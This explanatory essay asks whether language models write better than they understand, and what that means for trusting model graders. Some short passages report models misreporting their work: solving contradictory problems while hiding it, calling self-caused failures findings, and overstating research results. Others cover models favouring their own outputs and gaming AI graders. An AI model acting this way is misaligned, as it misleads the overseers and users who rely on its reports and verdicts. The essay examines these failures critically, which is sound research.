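Sun and colleagues suspect that the cause is training, because developers mostly reward reasoning models for reaching the right answer, but their study did not test this. It included three process reward models, which developers train specifically to check solutions step by step, and a fourth model built to make judgments. The four caught between 42% and 68% of the flaws in solutions that reached the right answer, so training a model to check steps was not enough to make it catch these flaws reliably.

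One possible reason is the way developers label the steps. Paying people to check each one is expensive, so developers often have a model continue from a given step many times and see how often it reaches the right answer. A strong model can fill in a missing step or fix a jumbled one and still reach the right answer. The bad step then gets a good label, and the process reward model learns to accept steps like it.

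Rewarding a model for its verdicts may have the same problem. Chen and colleagues used such rewards to improve small models' judging, but if a verdict counts as correct whenever it matches the final answer, a model can earn the reward without checking how the solution got there. Sun and colleagues suggest that accepting bad arguments should have bad consequences for a model, as it often does for people.

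Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 did better than the other models, especially on missing premises and shuffled steps. Sun and colleagues think new training methods may be the reason.

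## Whether a reversed order would show an alien kind of mind

Even if language models write better than they understand on some tasks, this would not necessarily show that they have alien minds that work in a way no human mind does.

*The Generative AI Paradox* makes a more modest claim. It says that models have a different "configuration of capabilities" from people, and that we should study them as a "counterpoint" to human intelligence rather than a parallel. It also warns that human-like text may come from mechanisms unlike ours, but its experiments did not look for such mechanisms. Getting from this claim to an alien mind takes more steps:

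1. People who produce expert language always understand it.
2. Some models produce expert language that they don't understand.
3. So these models combine abilities in a way that no person does.
4. Only a mechanism that people lack could produce this combination.
5. Anything that works by such a mechanism has a different kind of mind.

The first premise goes further than *The Generative AI Paradox*, which says only "nearly always". If some people are exceptions, a model might just resemble them.

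### Defining a haiku and recognising one

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives a more careful argument that models combine abilities in a way no person does. The argument starts with exams. An examiner can't ask a student about every possible haiku, but doesn't need to, because people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight syllables instead of seven will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will reveal the mistake.

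The researchers define an interpretation of a concept, f, as a rule that marks each relevant piece of text as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f\*, and F is the set of all interpretations that a person might have. A keystone is a smallest set of questions, S, for which the following holds:

if f is in F, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

Any person who gets the keystone questions right has understood the concept. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it gets them right but interprets the concept incorrectly. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

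GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then failed to write lines that rhymed. When asked, it correctly answered that they didn't rhyme. Its judgment was therefore ahead of its production, which is the usual human order, but it is strange that it could explain the scheme and not use it.

The researchers used definitions as keystones for 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The models then had to classify examples of the concepts they had defined correctly, produce examples that met certain conditions, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. In a separate test, the models produced examples and counterexamples, then classified them in a new conversation. These are the failure rates, with both classification tests corrected so that 100% means no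 better than guessing:

| Model | Classifying examples from people | Producing an example | Editing an example | Classifying its own example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 57% | 43% | 36% | 19% |
| Claude 3.5 | 49% | 23% | 29% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 38% | 35% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 54% | 41% | 43% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57% | 38% | 36% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47% | 39% | 52% | 4% |
| Qwen2-VL | 66% | 62% | 52% | 13% |

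The overall failure rates were 55% for classifying people's examples and 40% each for producing and editing. The 55% rate means that about 28% of the answers were wrong, so it sounds worse than it is.

All seven models did better at producing examples than at classifying examples written by people, which fits the reversed order. But a model can choose an easy example when producing one, and it has no such choice when classifying. The human-written psychology examples were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and even experts may disagree about which biases some of the posts show.

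Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models hold conflicting ideas of the same concept. This fits GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, whose answers contradicted roughly three in ten of their own examples, but not the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, whose answers contradicted only about 2%. R1's answers often differed from the experts' but were rarely inconsistent with each other. This resembles the consistent mistake of the person who always counts eight syllables.

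In another test, the researchers gave nine models exam questions. When a model answered correctly, they had it write related questions with right and slightly wrong answers, then mark those answers. Claude 3.5 wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that they were third cousins, and then rejected its own answer. Across all the models, about 31% of the marks were wrong.

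However, the two tests of self-contradiction rank different models as worst. Claude 3.5 had the best result of the nine models on the exam questions but often contradicted itself about its own examples. Gemini 2.0 had the worst result on the exam questions but rarely contradicted itself about its examples. So neither test reliably measures how coherent a model's ideas are in general.

The biggest weakness is that no people took these tests. If some people can define the sunk cost fallacy but often fail to recognise it, then a definition isn't a keystone and the models' mistakes aren't potemkins. The researchers acknowledge that a student might state the quadratic formula without understanding it. So they tried requiring several correct classifications too, which improved later performance only modestly. But they counted a model as understanding a concept only if it then answered all of the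 next ten questions correctly. A model that was right 90% of the time would pass that test about a third of the time.

The researchers also give examples of mistakes they think nobody who understood the concept would make. These examples and the failure rates are good evidence that a correct definition was less informative about models from 2024 and early 2025 than we might expect. They are much weaker evidence that no person would show the same combination of successes and failures.

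### Fluent speech after a stroke

Some people seem to speak better than they understand. The best-known cases are people with Wernicke's aphasia, a language disorder usually caused by damage to a brain area important for understanding speech. According to *From thought to language*, they speak fluently and mostly grammatically, but often say little that makes sense and don't notice. *Speech and Language Therapists' Views and Experiences* reports that the condition accounts for about 15% of aphasia cases soon after a stroke and 5% a year later.

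But their production is also impaired. *Varieties of semantic 'access' deficit in Wernicke's aphasia and semantic aphasia* describes eight patients who spoke in sentences but said things like "papple" for "apple", and made mistakes when naming things or repeating single words. These patients show that fluency can survive a serious loss of comprehension, but not that someone could write GPT-4's coherent story about three friends building a house without understanding it.

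In *Comparison of Large Language Model with Aphasia*, Watanabe, Inoue and colleagues (2025) looked for similarities between brain activity and the activity inside language models. They treated changes in activity as a ball rolling between valleys, and measured how long it stayed in each valley and how often it moved to another. By these measures, activity in four language models was closer to that of people with Wernicke's aphasia than to that of healthy people.

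This is weak evidence that the models share the patients' problem. Only six of the 52 people in the "receptive aphasia" group had Wernicke's aphasia. The other 46 had conduction aphasia, which *Speech and Language Therapists' Views and Experiences* lists among the types without comprehension impairments. One of the models, ALBERT, learned to fill in missing words rather than to hold a conversation, so the measure may have little to do with fluent talk. Watanabe and colleagues also warn that models' false statements may have different causes from the patients' symptoms. In any case, a real similarity to a human brain disorder would make the models seem less alien.

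### Repeating words and reading them aloud

People with echolalia repeat what others say. A child asked "Do you want juice?" might repeat the question. She may be asking for juice, or she may not have understood. Either way, somebody else chose the words, so echolalia is poor evidence about whether people can compose sentences they don't understand.

Hyperlexia is a similar case in reading. Hyperlexic children read words aloud unusually well but have much more trouble understanding them. *Enhanced interest in letters and numbers in autistic children* reports hyperlexia in 6 to 20% of autistic children, depending on the criteria. *Meta-linguistic awareness skills in Chinese-speaking children with hyperlexia* suggests that reading aloud in Chinese may work by linking each whole character directly to its pronunciation. A child could then say the word correctly without using its meaning. Hyperlexic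 children do say words better than they understand them, but they again get the words from the text.

### Williams syndrome

Children with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, are often sociable and talkative but have great difficulty with spatial tasks. *Williams syndrome* cites a study in which 84% of 43 school-age children had fluent, articulate speech. Some parents said their children could say many words without understanding them.

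D'Souza, D'Souza and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Comprehension–Production Vocabulary Gap Through Neural Networks and Cross‐Syndrome Evidence*, checked this with vocabulary checklists for 67 children with Williams syndrome. Of these, 47 said more words than typical children who understood the same number, compared with only 9 of 27 children with Down syndrome. The children with Williams syndrome therefore had a smaller gap between comprehension and production, but the gap did not reverse.

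Like many such checklists, though, this one could not have shown a reversal, because it counted a spoken word only if the child also understood it. Other research makes a general reversal unlikely. *Music and Language in Williams Syndrome*, a review, says that people with the syndrome understand more words than they regularly use, even though they talk fluently.

D'Souza and colleagues also built a small neural network to investigate what might shrink the gap. One part learned the sounds of 20 invented words, another learned the appearance of the objects they named, and connections between the two parts linked words to objects. The objects varied more in appearance than the words did in sound, just as dogs vary more than the spoken word "dog" does. The network learned to find the object for a word more easily than the word for an object.

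The researchers then tried 17 ways of impairing the network. One slowed learning and shrank the gap by about half. This version of the network had fewer units and noisier input, and its visual part was worse at grouping similar objects, so it learned each dog almost separately.

The simulation shows only one possible cause, since the researchers chose the settings that gave comprehension its initial lead and then picked the impaired version that best matched the children. But it shows that the gap can change greatly without a fundamentally different kind of system.

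### Speaking ahead of understanding in autism

Clinicians have also reported that autistic children often speak better than they understand. Kwok and colleagues combined 74 studies in *Meta-analysis of receptive and expressive language skills in autism spectrum disorder* (2015) and found no evidence that this pattern was common. On average, both abilities were about 1.5 standard deviations below those of typical children, and the result did not depend on age or on whether parents or clinicians assessed the child.

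Some studies find the reversed order, particularly in young children. *The use of technology-assisted intervention in vocabulary learning* describes a study in which autistic two-year-olds scored higher for speaking than for understanding on two tests. *Language delay aggregates in toddler siblings of children with autism spectrum disorder* reports that even the non-autistic siblings of autistic children had more trouble with understanding than with speaking.

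Gankin, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Receptive and expressive language phenotyping in over 62,000 autistic individuals*, note that findings are mixed on whether comprehension or production is ahead. They used parents' reports to sort 62,414 autistic people into four broad groups. The 9.7% who could typically speak in several connected sentences also understood complex grammar and stories. No group combined advanced speech with very limited comprehension, but groups this broad could hide rare cases.

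Even a clearly higher score for speaking than for understanding on these tests wouldn't necessarily mean the order is reversed. The tests usually compare a child with others of the same age, and typical children understand more words than they say. Suppose a three-year-old speaks like a typical two-year-old but understands like a typical child of twenty months. She would score higher for speaking, yet she may still understand many more words than she says.

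Subject to that caution, *A large receptive–expressive gap in bilingual children* suggests how rare an advantage in speaking over understanding is outside autism. Of 406 children, 6.2% scored higher for speaking, and the difference was significant in only four children.

Wernicke's aphasia and children who use some grammar correctly before they understand it both show that fluent speech doesn't always require good comprehension. But none of these people produce expert work, so they don't refute the claim that people understand the expert language they produce, although the clinical evidence hardly tests it.

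### Why speaking and listening differ for any system

A gap between producing and recognising can come from the tasks themselves, because they present different problems to any system that does both. So even if no person combined abilities as models do, the models' combination wouldn't have to come from a strange mechanism.

In *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry*, a survey without experiments, Peyrichou (2026) explains this using formal grammars, which are sets of rules for building strings of symbols. A program can use a grammar either to generate a string or to check whether a given string follows the rules. The valid strings are the same in both cases, but the two tasks can take very different amounts of work.

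Generating a string from a grammar takes a number of steps proportional to the number of rules applied, so applying twice as many rules doubles the work. For a common class of grammars, a standard method of checking whether a string fits the grammar takes a number of steps proportional to the cube of the string's length, so doubling the length multiplies the work by eight.

Peyrichou warns against concluding that generating is always easier. Random sentences are easy to generate but useless, and generating a sentence with a particular meaning or form can be extremely hard, as GPT-4's results with precise writing instructions suggest. More generally, a speaker usually has some choice of sentence, while a listener has to deal with whatever sentence arrives.

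A speaker also knows what she means. If she says "I saw the man with the telescope", she knows who had the telescope, but her listener may not. In information theory, the listener's remaining uncertainty about the message, X, after receiving the signal, Y, is written H(X|Y), and it can be greater than zero.

A difference between producing and understanding isn't enough to show that a model works in an alien way. But the difference between the two tasks doesn't fully explain the results in *The Generative AI Paradox*, because people face the same difference. If people choose the right news summary and GPT-4 doesn't, something about GPT-4 or how the researchers tested it must also matter.

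### Adding without adding like a person

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, object to "mechanistic chauvinism", their term for treating the human way of doing something as the only real way. A model can have an ability without using the human method, as long as its own method is general. For example, a model that learns a method of addition that works for any numbers can add, even if people use a different method. A model that has only memorised a huge table of sums can't, because it will fail on a sum that isn't in the table.

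One might reply that human thought is the right standard, because people are the only clear example we have of thinking with language and models learn from human writing. Millière and Rathkopf agree that we have to start by looking for human abilities in models. But they think we should revise our categories as we learn how models work, and should not require a model to resemble humans in order to have an ability.

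They also warn against assuming that a failure shows a missing ability. Their warning resembles Hu and Frank's argument about task demands, but it adds two causes of failure inside the model, one of which is too little computation. They describe an experimental model that had to work out why someone making lamps from glow sticks and jars needed larger jars. After a few steps of internal processing, it favoured the answer that the jars were too big. With more steps, it favoured the correct answer, that the glow sticks were too big.

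The other cause is interference. Researchers have found that a network can learn a general method for a kind of arithmetic while its memorised answers still interfere with that method. Its scores on new problems improve once training removes the memorised answers. Similarly, a habit of trusting any argument that reaches the right answer could override a model's good method for judging arguments.

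These arguments weaken the conclusion that models don't really understand because they understand differently. They do less to defend a model that defines slant rhyme and then can't recognise one. By Millière and Rathkopf's standard, the model's grasp of the concept isn't general enough, unless something else about the test caused the mistake.

They also suggest that research on models may eventually need new categories of mental ability, so a model could be both competent and quite unlike us.

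### History, mechanism and kind of mind

"Alien" can mean a different learning history, a different mechanism or a different kind of mind, and each needs its own evidence.

Models have a different learning history from children. *The Generative AI Paradox* points out that an average reader would need over 32 years to read Wikipedia alone, so models may reuse solutions they have seen where people have to reason. It also suggests that because models learn from many writers at once, they may produce text that is typical of its kind but lacks the consistency of a single person. Finally, it suggests that developers may have favoured production because it is more valuable to users. The paper didn't test any of these ideas.

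Researchers could test whether a model's training causes a reversal by training copies of the model in different ways and seeing whether the order changes. Chen and colleagues did something similar by rewarding some small models for solving problems and others for judging solutions, but they did not compare the models with people.

However, an unusual history doesn't make a mind alien. *What do autistic children who are interested in letters and numbers do with them?* says that hyperlexic children learn in a different order from their peers and through different mechanisms. But Nation considers hyperlexia part of the normal variation in reading in *Reading skills in hyperlexia*.

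Evidence for a different mechanism has to come from inside the model. If writing and judging rely on separate processes, researchers should be able to disrupt either one while leaving the other mostly intact. Sun and colleagues changed models' verdicts by altering their internal activity, but they didn't test whether this also affected how the models solved problems.

We would also need to know how people catch their own speech errors, which is still in dispute. Speakers sometimes stop within 100 to 150 milliseconds of a mistake, too soon to have heard it. Roelofs (2020), in *Self-Monitoring in Speaking*, argues that speakers check planned words with the same system they use to understand other people. Nozari, Dell and Schwartz argue that the speech system itself detects a conflict, such as when "cat" and "dog" are almost equally active.

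Some people with aphasia understand other people well but miss their own mistakes, and some show the opposite pattern. Nozari and colleagues take this as evidence that people catch some of their own mistakes without relying on comprehension. Roelofs replies that checking one's own speech also requires comparing the planned word with the intended one, and that brain damage can affect this step separately. If Nozari and colleagues are right, models may differ from us less than they seem to.

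Showing that language models have a different kind of mind would take much broader evidence than a gap between two abilities. Research on Williams syndrome is a warning against inferring too much from such a gap. Some researchers once took the good speech of children with the syndrome as a sign that language was a separate part of the mind that the syndrome had spared. D'Souza and colleagues instead explain the children's unusual vocabulary through general learning and vision.

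Evidence of an alien kind of mind would be more convincing if the same pattern of mistakes appeared across many tasks and in models with very different training, but in no group of people. The pattern should also predict new mistakes better than human categories such as forgetting or misunderstanding do. A good start would be to test people on the same 32 concepts that Mancoridis and colleagues gave models and see, for example, whether anyone who can define a slant rhyme fails to recognise one.

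## What the order says about trusting a model's verdicts

It is hard to check directly how well someone judges a skill, so we look at how well they perform it themselves. A driving examiner can drive, and a professor who marks essays has usually written good ones. Judging people's verdicts this way is reasonable as long as people who do something well can usually tell when someone else has done it well.

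Researchers now use models to grade other models' answers, and developers use models' verdicts as rewards in training. The order of comprehension and production seems to matter for how far to trust those verdicts. If a model can write or solve problems well without being a good judge, an impressive answer is a weaker reason to trust its verdicts than it would be for a person.

### Which ability is ahead, and whether one predicts the other

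The argument for trusting a good essayist's marks assumes that better writers are also better judges. It doesn't depend on whether models are better at writing or at judging. Three models might solve 95%, 85% and 75% of a set of problems, and judge 75%, 65% and 55% of solutions correctly. All three are better at solving, but their solving scores still show which is the best judge. Three other models might solve 90%, 80% and 70%, and judge 70%, 80% and 90% correctly. Their average scores for solving and judging are equal, yet the best solver is the worst judge.

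So neither the normal order nor the reversed one is enough by itself to tell us whether a model that solves problems well will also judge answers well. Someone choosing a judge should care more about how well solving ability predicts judging ability than about which comes first.

The inference also runs only from skill at making something to skill at judging it. A film critic may be an excellent judge without being able to direct, but that is no reason to distrust a director's opinion of a film. The inference would be doubtful only if many good directors could not recognise a good film. The belief that people who are good at making something can usually judge it rests more on everyday experience than on measurement.

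### Do good solvers make good judges?

Models that solve problems better also tend to judge answers better. *S2J* (2025) found this in generative reward models, which write out an assessment of an answer that developers can use as a reward in training. Models that solved problems about equally well also judged answers about equally well. The paper concludes that a model's ability to solve problems limits its ability to judge answers.

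But they also found that the models often misjudged answers to problems they could solve. The researchers describe the ideal as:

P(judges correctly | solves correctly) = 1

This standard requires that a model never misjudge an answer to a problem it can solve. Oh and colleagues held their trivia judges to it too. Human markers would also fail to meet it, so a model's failure doesn't show that the link between solving and judging is weaker in models than in people.

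The link also appears when the same model judges different problems. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) had two models assess the steps of solutions to problems from two mathematics sets. The models were 34 to 46 percentage points more accurate on problems they had solved correctly themselves.

That is a large difference, but part of it may come from how hard the problems are. A long and intricate problem is hard to solve and its solutions are hard to mark, so the two scores would fall together even if neither ability helped the other. A better test would compare how well two models mark solutions to the same problem when only one of them had solved it, and repeat this over many problems.

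Solving scores are also little help in choosing a judge when every model does well. All nine models that Sun and colleagues tested solved at least 94.7% of the problems, but the share of flaws they caught in solutions with right answers ranged from 25.2% to 83.4%.

In engineering, the link between solving problems and judging answers seems weaker. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) gave models 200 problems about trusses, the frameworks of bars that hold up many roofs and bridges. It tested whether they could solve the problems, whether they gave in to a student's mistaken claims, and whether they could find errors in a student's work. The models that were best at solving the problems weren't necessarily the most reliable at judging students' claims and work.

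A judge may also notice a fault and not act on it. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) found that models sometimes recognised that a problem was contradictory but still reported it as solved. In one problem, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 set aside a figure that didn't fit and gave the answers that followed from the rest. An engineer might sensibly do the same with a faulty reading, but a client who saw only the answers would not know anything was wrong.

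The evidence is weakest for everyday language. Sieker and Zarrieß found that judging an item correctly didn't reliably predict speaking correctly about it. Because association is symmetric, their result counts against inferring correct judgments from correct answers as well as the reverse. Their tasks were narrow, though.

A model's ability to solve mathematics problems is therefore some guide to how well it will judge solutions. It is less clear that a model that writes good prose also judges prose well.

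### Marking one's own work

Models often judge text that they or a closely related model wrote, a position we would avoid putting people in. Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4 tended to prefer its own summaries. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater capability didn't reduce this preference and could increase it.

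Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model's work may be better. A model that wrote the best of ten essays should choose its own. To show a bias, researchers need cases where somebody else's work is better and the model still picks its own.

The research organisation Epoch AI found such cases when it tested whether models could do its staff's jobs. In the first round, in October, six models each got one attempt at 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research reports, with about as much background as a new employee would get (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models in the November round met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Models also preferred their own output to better human work.

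Epoch itself decided that the human work was better, and an organisation can be attached to its own style too. That attachment matters more when judging a chart than when judging a calculation.

A model can also overrate its work without favouring it over anyone else's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. GPT-6 Astra gave them too few tokens to finish, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, when a careful researcher would have asked why so many runs were empty.

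In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) had models look for a new training technique that would match one from a recent paper the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gains. Owen and Bye warn in the subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise".

Self-preference can be small when the judge has a good reference answer to compare with. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a collection of puzzles written by people, used three judges: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It compared each judge's scores for models from its own family with the average of the other two judges' scores for the same models. When the reference answers were fragmentary, Claude Opus 4.8 gave other Claude models 1.4 points more than the other judges did. The paper suggests that family preference appears where an incomplete reference leaves the judge some freedom.

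This probably understates the preference, because one of the two judges in the comparison was also a Claude model. If Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same bonus and GPT-5.6 Sol gave none, the real bonus would have been 2.8 points. Even a bonus of that size is much less serious than choosing inferior work, and it suggests a simple remedy for anyone who has a full set of correct answers.

### Out of a thousand solutions

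The size of the gap between how well someone answers questions and how well they mark answers is a poor guide to how good a judge they are. A person who guesses on true-or-false questions and tosses a coin to mark other people's answers would be right about half the time on both tasks, and so would have no gap.

The results from Sun and colleagues show this. Before any correction for guessing, Claude Fable 5's gap between solving and marking was at least 11 points, compared with six for people. The model's gap was larger because it was so good at solving. It still caught more of the flaws behind right answers (83.4%, compared with 74.5% for people), even though the models' set of problems included harder ones.

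Someone who relies on a model to judge solutions needs to know how many of the solutions it approves are flawed. If Claude Fable 5 marked 1,000 solutions, 200 of them flawed, it would miss 16.6% of the flawed ones, or about 33. If we assume that it passes 95% of the 800 sound solutions, it would approve 760 of those. About 33 of the 793 solutions it approved, or 4%, would then be flawed.

The general formula is:

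flawed share of approvals = f(1 − c) ÷ [f(1 − c) + (1 − f)p]

Here f is the share of all solutions that are flawed, c is the share of flawed solutions that the judge catches, and p is the share of sound solutions that it passes. For people, p is 83.1%. For both models, the calculation assumes 95%, which is within the range that Sun and colleagues found. These are the results when 5%, 20% or 50% of the solutions are flawed:

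| Judge | 5% flawed | 20% flawed | 50% flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.9% | 4% | 15% |
| People | 1.6% | 7% | 23% |
| GPT 5 | 2.6% | 11% | 34% |

The assumption about sound solutions makes little difference. If Claude Fable 5 passed only 90.5% of them, the lowest figure for any of the nine models, the 4% would still round to 4%. The share of flawed solutions at the start matters far more. With the same judge, fewer than one in a hundred approved solutions are flawed for a class of good students, compared with 15 in a hundred for a class in which half the solutions are flawed.

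People also reject more sound solutions than the models do. If 200 of 1,000 solutions were flawed, people would reject about 135 sound ones, compared with 40 for either model. Nearly half of the solutions people rejected would be sound. That may be acceptable for a safety inspection, where checking again takes little effort, but not for an exam.

All of these figures are for flawed solutions that reach the right answer. Models would do better on ordinary homework, which also contains wrong answers, because they nearly always catch those.

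The calculation doesn't use the gap between solving and judging. GPT 5 does worse than people here because it misses more flaws, and it would do just as badly if it were also bad at solving the problems.

### Where to look for mistakes

The possibility that models reverse the order is still a reason not to treat clear writing as evidence that a model judges well. Doing so works with people. When a student explains a difficult proof clearly, we assume that she understands it and may trust her opinion of someone else's. But nearly every current model writes clearly, so we can't use clear writing to tell which models judge well.

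The same applies to the reasons a model gives for its verdict. GPT 6 Astra gave full marks to the circular solution about Jeff's toy trucks, and a reader who checked only whether its explanation made sense would probably have accepted that score.

The evidence also suggests which verdicts to check. Models rarely approve solutions with wrong answers, so a teacher with limited time should focus on the solutions the model has approved and read the steps, not just the last line. The model's verdicts on its own work and on problems it fails to solve are also worth checking.

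### Trying the judge on the job

A judge's accuracy on a particular task has to be measured on that task. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but on tasks from Epoch's own work GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points lower than Claude Fable 5.2. Those tasks mostly involve producing work rather than judging it, but there is no reason to expect a general score to predict judging any better.

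Such a test can be fairly small. If a model catches 83 of 100 solutions with known flaws, its true rate is probably between about 75% and 89%. That range is narrow enough to distinguish Claude Fable 5 from GPT 5, but not from a human marker who catches 80%. The test should also include sound solutions, or a judge that rejects everything will get a perfect score.

### Three judges that agree

It is easy to ask several models for a second opinion, but this helps only if they make different mistakes. We can't learn whether they do by comparing how well models solve problems with how well they judge answers.

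The three judges in *Puzzling-Bench* agreed with one another on about 95 to 97% of 1,540 answers, and replacing one judge with another never changed a model's score by more than 1.6 points. The researchers conclude that better judges would make little difference.

High agreement suggests that two judges are consistent, but they may agree because both are usually right or because they make the same mistakes. They will agree about 96% of the time if each is wrong about 2% of the answers, independently of the other, and every time if both are wrong about the same 20%. To tell these cases apart, researchers need correct verdicts from another source so they can count how often the judges are wrong together.

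Different models may make the same mistakes. All nine models in the study by Sun and colleagues did badly on solutions with a missing step, so a majority vote would not have helped much there. The judges of the puzzles had reference answers, and they might agree less if they had to work out the answers themselves.

### Text written to please the judge

Most tests of models as judges use mistakes that nobody designed to escape notice. But a job applicant who knows that a model will read her letter has a reason to find out what it rates highly, and training one model to score well with another favors whatever outputs the judge rates highly.

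Even a good judge can be fooled by someone who keeps trying. Suppose a judge catches 83.4% of flawed solutions, and an author can submit different flawed versions until one passes. If the judge's verdicts on the versions are independent, the author has a 52% chance of getting one accepted within four attempts and an 84% chance within ten. These chances would be lower if the judge rejects every version for the same reason, but they could be higher if the author learns from each rejection.

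Sun and colleagues mention research in which weaker models misled stronger ones in debates, so greater capability doesn't guarantee that a model will resist persuasion. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is his impression rather than a measurement, but it illustrates the danger that a model better at producing persuasive text than at judging it could fool another copy of itself. Testing whether it would do so requires text written for that purpose.

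### Mistakes that nobody expects

Someone could accept all of this and still trust a person more than an equally accurate model, because people have built their checks around human mistakes. A head of department who reviews a colleague's marking knows to look at the scripts marked at the end of a long evening, the borderline grades and the essays by students the colleague dislikes. She would probably not think to check whether a solution with its steps in random order had been given full marks.

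Suppose a human marker and a model each give 50 wrong marks out of 1,000. If the head of department finds 80% of the human's mistakes but only 30% of the model's, 10 of the human's wrong marks remain and 35 of the model's. The percentages are invented, but the argument is sound, and it gives the order some importance that the calculation of approved errors leaves out. If a judge can solve a problem perfectly and still accept nonsense about it, our usual checks may miss something.

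The strength of the argument depends on how unfamiliar the mistakes are. *The Shared Word* (2026) compares models' results on Dutch word puzzles with three human judgments of each puzzle. Models generally did better on the puzzles that more people got right. Aya Expanse 32B, for example, solved 18% of the puzzles that all three people missed and 47% of those that all three got right. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that everyone missed, and the researchers found no single reason why.

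These tests measured solving, so they are only indirect evidence about judging. The people in Sun and colleagues' experiment had some of the same weaknesses as the models when marking, such as overlooking missing steps.

Unfamiliar mistakes can also be an advantage if a person and the model mark the same work separately. People missed 25.5% of the flaws behind right answers, and Claude Fable 5 missed 16.6%. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both miss the same flaw about 4% of the time. If the model missed only flaws that people also missed, adding a person would not help. So a model that makes different mistakes from people is more useful alongside a person who marks independently, although it is a worse replacement for a human marker whose work somebody reviews.

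Reviewers could learn what to look for in a model's marking, as they have with people, but they would have less time because developers replace their models every few months. Claude Fable 5 caught many of the shuffled steps and missing premises that earlier models had accepted, so a check designed for those models would now partly target mistakes that the newer model makes less often.
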